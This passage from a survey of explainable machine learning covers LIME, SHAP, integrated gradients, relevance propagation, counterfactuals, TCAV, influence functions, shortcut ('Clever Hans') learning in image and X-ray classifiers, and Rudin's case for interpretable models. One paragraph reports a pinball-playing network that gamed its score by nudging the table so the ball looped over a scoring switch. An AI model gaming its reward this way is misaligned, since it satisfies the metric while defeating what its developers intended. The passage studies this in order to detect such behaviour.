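LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model, but Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that its simple model may fit the original poorly. If a network labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, a list of image patches cannot express the reason, because the tone covers the whole image. If the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no short sum of scores will fit it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the sampled inputs and showing the result to the user, which would at least warn of a poor fit. Random sampling adds another source of error. They consider LIME fairly robust to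 it because distant samples carry little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations and warns against overlooking them.

### Shapley values and SHAP

In the lender's model, income raises the refusal probability from 0.2 to 0.5 if it becomes known before the postcode, but only from 0.6 to 0.7 if it becomes known after. Income's contribution could therefore be given as either 0.3 or 0.1, and there is no reason to prefer one over the other.

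The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had solved a similar problem in 1953, which was how to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among players who achieve more together than apart. His solution is to let the players join in every possible order, note how much each one adds on joining, and take the average. With two features there are two orders. If income comes first, it adds 0.3 and the postcode then adds 0.2. If the postcode comes first, it adds 0.4 and income then adds 0.1. Income therefore gets (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2 and the postcode gets (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3. The scores sum to 0.5, exactly the rise from 0.2 to 0.7. In general, with n features, the score of feature i is

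φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is how much the output changes when i becomes known too. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the lender example, each share is 1/2.

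Researchers had already used Shapley values to explain models when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, now one of the best-known explanation methods. They showed that LIME and five other methods produce explanations of the same form, a base value plus one score per feature. They then proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions within this form:

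- the base value and the scores add up to the model's output;
- a missing feature gets a score of zero;
- if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every combination as it did before, its score does not fall.

LIME's total of 0.72 for an output of 0.7 breaks the first condition.

Lundberg and Lee also found that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if the analyst replaces the closeness weights with a particular set of weights. The new weights are infinite for the complete and the empty input, so the lender's simple model must match 0.7 and 0.2 exactly, and the scores are 0.2 and 0.3. This is useful because the exact formula needs v for every combination of features, more than a million for 20 features, while the fitting procedure needs only a sample of them. For models built from decision trees, a variant called TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly.

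### What it means not to know a feature

The proof applies to any v, so it doesn't settle what the model's output is when a feature is unknown. Most models cannot run with a blank where the income should be, and the analyst has to fill it in. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) compares three ways of doing so:

- the *baseline* approach uses one fixed stand-in, such as the average income;
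- the *marginal* approach draws stand-ins from all applicants, regardless of what is already known about this one, and averages the outputs;
- the *conditional* approach draws stand-ins only from applicants who share the known features, so a wealthy postcode brings mostly high incomes with it.

Suppose a second lender's model ignores income. It returns 0.8 for applicants from the north of the city and 0.2 for those from the south. Half of all applicants live in each part, but 90% of low earners live in the north. For a low earner from the north, the base value is 0.5 and the output is 0.8. On the marginal approach, learning her income leaves the expected output at 0.5, so income gets 0 and the postcode gets 0.3. On the conditional approach, her low income makes it likely that she lives in the north, which raises the expected output to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Income then gets 0.12 and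 the postcode 0.18. Both calculations follow Shapley's formula correctly, but the conditional one gives two-fifths of the credit to income, which the model never uses.

The same thing happens with real data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years among 25,535 people in a US health survey. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave credit to body mass index because it is correlated with the features the model used, while marginal Shapley values gave it none.

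Chen and colleagues argue that marginal values are true to the model, conditional values are true to the data, and neither approach is right in general. They first tested this on records from a lending site. For each applicant, they reset features to the average one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracked the model's estimate of default risk. The estimate fell much faster when they used the marginal scores to set the order. This was close to inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly the change that resetting it produces.

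Their second test used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. The conditional scores recovered more of the 40 because they spread credit across correlated genes, while the model had selected only some of those genes.

For a person checking whether a model works as intended, marginal values look like the better starting point, since they attribute nothing to a feature the model ignores. However, computing them requires running the model on combinations that never occur, such as an 18-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and the model's behaviour there may be meaningless. Conditional values avoid such cases but depend on estimates of how the features vary together, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds them highly sensitive to sparse data. If developers removed a sensitive feature and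 the model reconstructs it from others, conditional values can show an auditor the connection, though Chen and colleagues note that a simple analysis of correlations would do so too.

A user who reads "SHAP values" in a report often can't tell whether they are conditional or marginal. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values as conditional, but their main approximations assume that features are independent, which gives marginal values. The word "interventional" adds to the confusion, because Chen and colleagues use it for marginal values, while *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for stand-ins that follow the causal links between features.

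### Gradients and heat maps

LIME and SHAP may need thousands of runs of the model to explain one output. An analyst with access to a neural network's parameters can get scores much faster from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay the same.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used gradients to make "saliency maps" of photographs. Their program takes the network's score for a class, such as "dog", and works backwards through the network once to find the gradient for every pixel. A colour pixel has three gradients, for red, green and blue, and the program keeps the one with the largest magnitude. In the map, the brightest pixels are those where a tiny change would affect the score most. Because the map shows only magnitudes, the viewer can't tell whether a bright pixel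 counts for or against "dog".

The effect of a tiny change in an input may also fail to show how much that input matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though the output would have been 0 if x were 0. Similarly, if the hospital's infection network stopped raising its estimate above 40°C, a patient with a temperature of 41°C would get a score of zero for temperature.

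Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, *integrated gradients*, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x. For feature i the score is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The fraction α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient along this path, and the factor in front is the feature's change from its baseline value. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in x, which is 2, gives x a score of 1, the whole change in the output. The scores always sum to the difference between the outputs at x and x′, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps.

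The analyst still has to choose the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show how much this choice affects the result, using a model that multiplies two features, f = x₁ × x₂, at an input where both are 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2. From a baseline of (1, 0), the second feature gets all the credit because only it has changed. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image, on which most networks give a score near zero. A black pixel then matches the baseline and gets no credit, so the method could not show that a network had recognised a crow by its black feathers.

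Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two features, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The first feature is smaller all along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so integrated gradients give it the full score of 1. Shapley's method gives each feature 1/2, because the output stays at 0 until both features have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

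*Layer-wise relevance propagation* produces heat maps without gradients. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output as a quantity of "relevance" and pass it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron k divides its relevance Rₖ among the neurons that fed into it. In the basic rule, neuron i receives

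Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

where aᵢ is the output of neuron i, wᵢₖ is the weight on its connection to k, and the sum covers all the neurons that feed into k. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 0.8 received inputs of 3 and 1. It passes back 0.6 and 0.2. If the inputs were 3 and −1, it passes back 1.2 and −0.4, so evidence against the output keeps its sign. Every neuron adds up what it receives and divides it again, until all the relevance has reached the pixels.

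Bach and colleagues require the total to stay the same from layer to layer, but many rules satisfy this requirement and produce different maps. Bach and colleagues construct one that gives a misleading result, with every pixel counting in favour of the network's answer. The basic rule also produces enormous shares when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel out, so users add a small constant to the denominator or combine several rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* does both for images of tissue. A pathologist sees the slide with areas that count towards the network's classification in red and areas that count against it in blue.

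### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* names the smallest change to the input that would have altered the decision, as when a bank tells a refused applicant how much more income would have got her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such statements because people can use them without knowing how the model works. To find one, the lender's computer looks for the altered application x′ that solves

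argmin over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The original application is x, and y′ is the desired output, for instance a refusal probability below the lender's limit. The squared term measures how far the output for the altered application x′ is from y′, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The number λ sets the weight of the squared term. In practice the computer finds the best x′ for a given λ, raises λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. The search resembles training, except that the parameters stay fixed and the data change.

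Everything then depends on what counts as a small change. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between a value of feature k and its median. Suppose incomes typically lie £10,000 from the median and the number of credit cards typically lies one away. Earning £15,000 more is then a change of 1.5 and giving up three cards is a change of 3, so if either would get her the loan, the applicant hears about her income. A sum of absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

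Wachter and colleagues tried several distance measures on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance-test score and race. For one Black student with a grade average of 3.3, a test score of 28 and a below-average prediction, they looked for the smallest change that would have made the prediction average. Ordinary squared distance gave a grade average of 5.3, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale, and a test score of 28.9. Grade averages span a much narrower range than test scores, so even a change that is large for a grade average added little to the distance. With the MAD distance, the grade average stayed the same and the test score rose to 33.5.

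Both answers also changed the student's race to white. Race is a 0-or-1 feature in these data, but the computer at first returned −0.3, so Wachter and colleagues had to restrict it to those two values. The change is evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. However, an explanation that leaves race unchanged does not show that the network ignores race, because the explanations for white students left it unchanged even though they came from the same network. Wachter and colleagues doubt that explanations of individual decisions are the right tool for finding systematic bias, and they expect large-scale statistics to do better.

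Most decisions have several counterfactuals, and the closest may be useless to someone who cannot change the feature it involves. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people a varied selection, which a computer can find by starting its search from different random points. However, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) that changing a feature to improve a model's output may not improve the real outcome. For example, treating a symptom could lower a patient's predicted risk without affecting the illness.

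### Concepts and training examples

Heat maps show where in an image a network's evidence lies, but people often want to know something else. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses a network that rates how strongly a picture suggests a doctor. Someone might want to know whether the concept "woman" affects the rating, but no pixel corresponds to that concept.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes TCAV, testing with concept activation vectors, which can test whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras. The analyst collects a set of pictures of striped things, as few as 30 in some of the paper's experiments, and a set of random pictures. She runs both sets through the network and records the neurons' outputs at one layer. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets of outputs, and the direction from "random"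 towards "striped" becomes the concept's vector. For each zebra photograph, the computer then calculates whether moving the layer's outputs slightly in that direction would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of photographs for which it would, so 80 out of 100 gives a score of 0.8.

Even a meaningless collection of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and reject the concept unless the scores differ reliably from 0.5. The final score describes a whole class of inputs, so TCAV is not strictly a local explanation. TCAV also counts only the direction of each effect, so a concept that raises every zebra score by a trivial amount would get the maximum score of 1.

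*Influence functions* trace an output back to the training data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, wanted to know how the model's error on one test case would change if a particular training example had been absent. The direct way to find out is to remove the example and retrain, which is far too slow to repeat for every example. They estimate the effect of giving training example z slightly more weight by

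I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The gradient ∇L(z) shows how training on z would change the parameters, and ∇L(z_test) shows how changing the parameters would affect the error on the test case. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the average loss over the training data and reflects how quickly that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. With n training examples, removing z changes the error on the test case by roughly −I/n, where I is the influence of z.

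Koh and Liang tested these estimates on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining. The theory assumes that the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum and that training has reached it. Neural networks generally violate both assumptions, though Koh and Liang report that the estimates are still informative.

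The reader sees a ranked list of training examples. For the pneumonia model, the list might show a doctor that an asthmatic patient's low predicted risk came from earlier asthmatic patients who survived, but she would still have to work out why they survived. She would also need to know what the sign of a score means, which differs between papers. In Koh and Liang's formula, a positive score means that giving the example more weight increases the error, whereas in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), it means that the example supports the model's prediction.

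### Matching the method to the question

Molnar advises in *Goals of Interpretability* that the goal should decide the method.

| Method | Question it answers | What the reader sees | Main choices the analyst makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which few components best account for the model's outputs on inputs similar to this one? | A short list of components with scores | Components, closeness measure and width, length of the list |
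| Shapley values, SHAP | How does the difference between the base value and this output divide among the features? | A base value and one score per feature | How to fill in unknown features |
| Plain gradients | Which features would affect the output most if they changed very slightly? | A heat map, often without signs | Which output to explain, how to combine colours |
| Integrated gradients | How does the change in output between a baseline and this input divide among the features? | One score per feature, or a heat map | Baseline |
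| Layer-wise relevance propagation | How much of the output reaches each pixel when the network's layers pass it back? | A heat map of evidence for and against | Rule for dividing relevance |
| Counterfactual explanation | What is the smallest change to the input that would have altered the decision? | A sentence, or several, about what would have had to be different | Distance measure, which features may change |
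| TCAV | Does a concept that people have chosen tend to raise the network's score for a class? | One number per concept and class | Example pictures, layer of the network |
| Influence functions | Which training examples affected this output most? | A ranked list of training examples | How to approximate the effect of retraining |

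## The view that explaining decisions exposes faulty models

Some of the researchers who built these methods argue that seeing the reasons behind a few well-chosen decisions can reveal that a model gets its answers in the wrong way, before anyone depends on it. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed LIME to help people decide whether to trust a whole model, as well as a single output. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) made a similar case using heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation. They argue that test scores alone cannot show whether a model has learned a valid strategy or one that depends on an accidental pattern in the data.

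### Why a good test score can hide a shortcut

Developers usually train a model on most of a dataset and test it on the rest. A model that has only memorised its training cases will do badly on the test cases, because they are new to it. But both sets come from the same source and share its peculiarities. In the hospital's records, blood-culture orders predict infection in both sets, so a network that depends on them scores well on the test. If the hospital used a larger test set from the same records, it would be more confident in the score, but the score would still be misleading.

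Ribeiro and colleagues measured how much accuracy on held-back data can overstate a model's accuracy on other text. They trained a classifier to tell posts in an atheist newsgroup from posts in a Christian one, and it got 94.0% of the held-back posts right. On web pages they then collected, 819 on each subject, it got 57.3% right, when guessing would get 50%. They also trained a second version after removing by hand many features that were unlikely to carry over to other texts. It scored lower on the held-back posts, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%, so a developer choosing by held-back accuracy would have picked the model that did worse on the web pages.

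LIME's explanation of one decision pointed to the cause by giving high scores to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were atheist. Other researchers had published classifiers for the same posts without noticing the problem. The headers don't account for the whole drop, because the cleaned version also lost almost 20 points on the web pages. Some of the drop probably comes from web pages being a different kind of text.

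Researchers often call this kind of failure the *Clever Hans effect*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it. Delzer and Bender (2026) add in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the effect is more likely with medical data. Because these data are scarce and expensive, and hospitals record them with different equipment, one accidental pattern can easily dominate what a model learns.

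### From one decision to a verdict on the model

The argument from an explanation to a judgement about the model has five steps, and each depends on an assumption.

| Step | In the newsgroup case | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a decision | Someone selects a post that the classifier labelled atheist | The fault affects this decision |
| Explain it | LIME lists "Posting", "Host" and "Re" | The list is faithful, and words are a suitable vocabulary for the fault |
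| Compare it with what people know | A reader sees that these words have no bearing on religion | The reader can tell a real connection from an accidental one |
| Judge the model | The developer expects it to fail on texts without such headers | The model relies on the pattern often, and the pattern will not hold in use |
| Repair it | The developer deletes the words and retrains | The model can learn something better, and the repair leaves valid features alone |

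Ribeiro and colleagues state some of these assumptions themselves. They require an explanation to match the model's behaviour near the input, and they rely on readers to bring knowledge of the subject that the model lacks. They also saw that the first step needs help, because nobody will read thousands of explanations. Their program SP-LIME explains many cases and gives each word j an importance

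Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

where Wᵢⱼ is the word's score in case i. It then picks a few cases for a person to read, one at a time, always adding the case that brings in the most importance not yet covered. A second post full of "Posting" and "Host" adds nothing new, so the program passes over it in favour of a post that the classifier decided on other grounds.

Explanations can reveal a fault in a model more easily than they can show that it has none. A single explanation that shows a clear dependence on message headers is a good reason to examine the model further. Ten sensible explanations are weaker evidence in the model's favour, since the fault may not appear in those ten inputs. Delzer and Bender make this point about heat maps and conclude that a person would have to examine a great many of them to rule out a shortcut.

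### Wolves, huskies and snow

The wolf and dog classifier that Molnar mentions comes from an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the model predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

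The researchers showed 27 graduate students, all with at least one course in machine learning, the model's answers for ten photographs of wolves and huskies. The model was right about eight and wrong about a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the model to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using rose from 12 to 25.

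The change is large, but the experiment is small and has no comparison group. Some students might have worked out the pattern just by looking at the photographs again, since the two errors were a strong hint and 12 students had already thought of snow. The students also judged only a bad model, so trust would have fallen in the same way if explanations simply made people suspicious.

Explanations might only make people suspicious of models in general, which wouldn't help them choose between two. Another of Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments tested whether explanations help with that choice. They recruited people on Mechanical Turk who knew a little about religion and weren't machine-learning experts. Each participant saw explanations from both newsgroup classifiers, six words for each of six posts, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. With 100 people in each condition,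 most picked the cleaned version, even though it had the lower test score. Participants chose better when SP-LIME selected the posts than when the posts were random.

### A tag on the horse pictures

Lapuschkin and colleagues found a fault that nobody had planted. They compared two image classifiers, a neural network and an older kind of model called a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses very well. The network's heat maps centred on the horse and rider, but for some pictures the older model's maps centred on a small line of text in the lower left corner that gave the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed before that it was distinctive of horses.

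The researchers needed the heat maps to know which corner of the pictures to edit. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older model's confidence in "horse" dropped sharply, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are direct evidence that the tag influenced the older model's output, and they would convince even someone who distrusted the heat maps.

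There was some luck in this. With a tag on one horse picture in five, a person who inspects five of them at random has about one chance in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) of seeing no tag at all. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed *spectral relevance analysis*, or SpRAy, which sorts the heat maps for a whole class into groups. In the version that Delzer and Bender describe, the computer first measures how similar each pair of heat maps hᵢ and hⱼ is:

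sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Identical heat maps get a similarity of 1, very different maps get almost 0, and σ sets how fast the similarity falls. The computer links each map only to its closest neighbours, puts the similarities of linked maps in a matrix S, and calculates L = I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix and D is the diagonal matrix of S's row sums. If the maps fell into four groups with no links between them, L would have four eigenvalues equal to zero. Real groups overlap a little, so the analyst looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump. The matching eigenvectors give each heat map a short list of coordinates, which an ordinary clustering program can use to sort the maps into groups. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses the same coordinates to plot the heat maps in two dimensions, so an analyst can look for separate clusters.

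For the horse pictures, SpRAy produced four groups. In one, the classifier relied on a horse and rider, and in another, on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it relied on the source tag, with portrait pictures in one group and landscape pictures in the other. A person still has to look at each group, identify what the classifier relied on, and decide whether that is acceptable, but checking four groups is manageable.

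SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network, which, unlike the other model, had seemed sound. The network accepted only square pictures, so the developers had filled in the borders of the others. In aeroplane pictures this filling was mostly plain blue, like the sky, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. A direct test again confirmed the finding, as changing how the borders were filled strongly affected the network's output.

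Another case from Lapuschkin and colleagues is harder to classify as a fault. A network that plays a pinball video game scored far above human level, yet its heat maps did not highlight the flippers. It had learned to nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. Lapuschkin and colleagues call this rational in terms of the score, but a real pinball machine would tilt and end the game. The heat maps helped them discover the strategy. Whether it is acceptable depends on whether the developer wanted a high score or a good pinball player.

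### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many teams reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) suspected a problem with the training data. The teams had typically taken positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so any difference between the collections would separate sick from healthy patients perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues built a data set of this kind from 408 positive images, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. They then trained a common type of network on it, as the published studies had done.

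The network did well on held-out images from the same dataset but lost half its predictive performance on images from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain. Simpler models showed the same drop. A network trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first set showed it too, even though the positive and negative Spanish images came from the same region.

To find out what the network was using, DeGrave and colleagues made heat maps with a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm, and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The researchers then swapped these letters between a positive and a negative image. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the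 positive one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had a larger effect. Moving the shoulders of a negative image up to the top corners, where they tend to be in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the markers can sway the network, but not how often they decide the answer.

An ordinary test at other hospitals had already exposed the problem here, and the explanations later supplied the cause. DeGrave and colleagues reply that such a test can miss shortcuts too. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both of their data sets, so a network that relies on position would keep some of its score at the new hospitals. Since half of the performance disappeared and part of the rest may come from shortcuts of this kind, they conclude that less than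 half reflects signs of disease. This inference is reasonable, though they did not measure the share directly. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a paper on shortcuts in recordings of patients' speech, cites similar evidence from Haynes and colleagues, who found that some COVID-19 models performed just as well when the lungs were covered up.

It is also unclear whether these networks harmed anyone. In a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave said that they were probably used rarely or never in clinical practice, although at least one had reached several hospitals. His colleague Joseph Janizek said that a network could seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that its problems became clear only over many images, a difficulty that SpRAy was meant to solve.

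Similar shortcuts have also turned up in larger models. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, examined PubMedCLIP, a general model of medical images that developers can adapt to many tasks. A COVID-19 classifier built on it reached 88.6% accuracy. It classified every image from one source correctly, but on the more varied source it wrongly identified COVID-19 in 40% of the healthy patients. Heat maps for pairs of images showed that PubMedCLIP treated two COVID-19 X-rays as similar because both had writing on them. Every classifier built on such a model can inherit the fault. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) concludes from several such findings that neither larger models nor training without human labels removes the problem.

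### Repairing a model once the fault is known

The simplest repair is to take the shortcut out of the data and train again. Ribeiro and colleagues asked ten Mechanical Turk workers to read explanations from the worse newsgroup classifier and mark words that it shouldn't use. They retrained the classifier once for each worker, showed explanations from each new classifier to five new people, and repeated this for a third round, which gave 250 classifiers. On average, each sequence of three rounds removed about 200 words in under 11 minutes. Accuracy improved considerably on the web pages, which none of the workers had seen or knew existed.

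Retraining is expensive for a large model, and nobody can delete a ruler from a photograph of a mole as easily as a word from a list. Researchers have therefore developed ways to correct the model itself. One family of them, introduced in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, uses a concept vector v of the kind that TCAV computes, here for the ruler. During use, the program replaces the outputs a of one layer with

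a′ = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

where v has length 1 and z is the average output for images without a ruler. Suppose the layer has two neurons, v is (1, 0), z is (1, 3), and an image with a ruler gives (5, 2). The corrected output is (1, 2). The later layers receive a normal amount of "ruler" and everything else stays as it was. Another method retrains the network with a penalty for any sensitivity to movement along v, so that it has a reason to use other evidence.

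In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) combined the search and the repair and applied them to skin photographs, images from inside the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart recordings. A well-known problem with the skin photographs is that coloured plasters tend to appear next to harmless moles, so a model may treat a plaster as a sign that a mole is benign. To measure the repairs, the team added their own artefacts, such as a black circle resembling the edge of a microscope's view on pictures of melanoma. They then compared accuracy on clean images with accuracy on images from every class with the artefact added.

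All of the repairs reduced the artefact's effect, but they did not eliminate it. With a version that corrects only images in which it detects the artefact, accuracy on the digestive-tract images was 97% when they were clean and 92% with the artefact. On the skin photographs, it was 87% and 60%, so the circle still misled the model in many cases. Correcting every image lowered accuracy on clean digestive-tract images to 83%, which Pahde and colleagues call collateral damage. The direction for the artefact can overlap with the direction for something medically useful, and the projection then removes both.

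*Counterfactual knowledge distillation* changes the training data instead. Suppose a classifier of smiling faces depends on a watermark that is usually bolder on the smiling ones. A computer alters a picture of an unsmiling person until the classifier changes its answer. If the mouth is the same and only the watermark is bolder, a human teacher labels the new picture "not smiling", and it goes into the training set as an exception to the shortcut. This can be repeated until most of the altered pictures show a smile. The method can work even if the original data contain no exceptions, a case in which most other methods fail.

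Delzer and Bender compared three explanation-based repairs with two well-known methods that don't use explanations. They deliberately made the task hard. In one version of most of their data sets, 98% of the images in each class followed the shortcut, and each group of exceptions had only 8 images for training and 2 for choosing settings. The explanation-based repairs generally did better, and counterfactual distillation was the most consistent. Bender had helped to develop that method, so an independent comparison would be useful. Choosing the settings for any of the repairs was also unreliable with only two images per group.

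Kauffmann and colleagues removed a fault from CLIP, a general-purpose model that learns from pictures and their captions. The model was relying on a printed logo to recognise garbage trucks. When they added the logo to every picture of a truck, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. They then switched off the parts of one early layer that responded most to text, and accuracy on the pictures with logos returned to 85.0%.

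### Faults that people could see and recognise

Snow, message headers, a source tag and the letters on an X-ray are all things that an explanation can highlight and a person can name, and all are plainly irrelevant once noticed. The record of successes is therefore strongest for faults that involve such features, and weaker when a feature is hard to highlight or name, or is not plainly irrelevant.

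A heat map has no particular spot to highlight when a shortcut is a property of the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that the contrast and sharpness of an X-ray, which depend on the machine and its settings, can act as shortcuts of this kind for COVID-19. When Pahde and colleagues used SpRAy, it easily grouped the heat maps with the black circle, which is always in the same place. Maps of photographs with rulers, which can lie anywhere, were scattered among the rest and formed a group only when the team analysed a deeper layer of the network. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy also worked poorly on complicated shortcuts, such as when a classifier of blond hair relies on whether the person is a man or a woman.

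Researchers can sometimes expose such a fault by changing what the explanation is about. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a program that looks for defects in manufactured goods by comparing photographs with pictures of sound ones. Ordinary heat maps mostly highlighted the real defects, along with a puzzling amount of background. The team had to think of dividing the scores by level of detail as well as by position before they could see that the background's share came from very fine detail unrelated to defects. When they switched to a better program for shrinking the photographs, which smooths out such detail, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Slightly blurring the input solved most of the problem.

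Even a clear explanation can leave people unsure whether a model is faulty. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports heat maps that highlighted the lower lungs, where a radiologist would look, but also tubes, heart-monitor wires and written annotations. The paper says only that the model may be using these extra features as shortcuts. Sicker patients have more tubes, so a model could get some answers right by detecting tubes, but the heat maps don't show how much it relies on them. Pahde and colleagues also warn that an unusual group of heat maps may reflect valid medical reasoning that the model seldom needs, so an expert has to judge each group.

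Experiments on repair often leave this judgement out. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) uses explanations to remove a watermark from training images before retraining. In place of human oversight, the experimenters supplied a mask showing exactly where the watermark was. Such an experiment tests whether a method can remove a known fault, but not whether a person would notice an unknown one.

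A doctor who saw the blood-culture order at the top of a faithful list of scores would probably be alarmed. But suppose the hospital's records also included how many times nurses had taken each patient's temperature. Nurses check more often on patients who worry them, so the network could use that number as a sign of the staff's suspicions instead. The doctor would then see "temperature readings" at the top of the list, which might well seem to her a sensible basis for an infection warning.

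## The view that important decisions need models simple enough to read

A doctor can judge a black box by its list of scores only if the list is faithful to the model, however much she knows about infections. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that hospitals, courts and lenders should stop depending on such lists and use models that people can read. Her two main premises are that a separate explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, and that on many problems a readable model is about as accurate as a black box. If both are true, an organisation that explains a black box on one of those problems risks being misled for little or no gain in accuracy.

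### Why a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere

Suppose an analyst explains the infection network with a three-line points rule. If the rule agreed with the network about every possible patient, the hospital could use the rule instead. Otherwise, the rule misdescribes the network for some patients. Rudin considers an explanation that agrees with its model 90% of the time. A doctor can't tell whether her patient is in the other 10%, so Rudin concludes that the doctor can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

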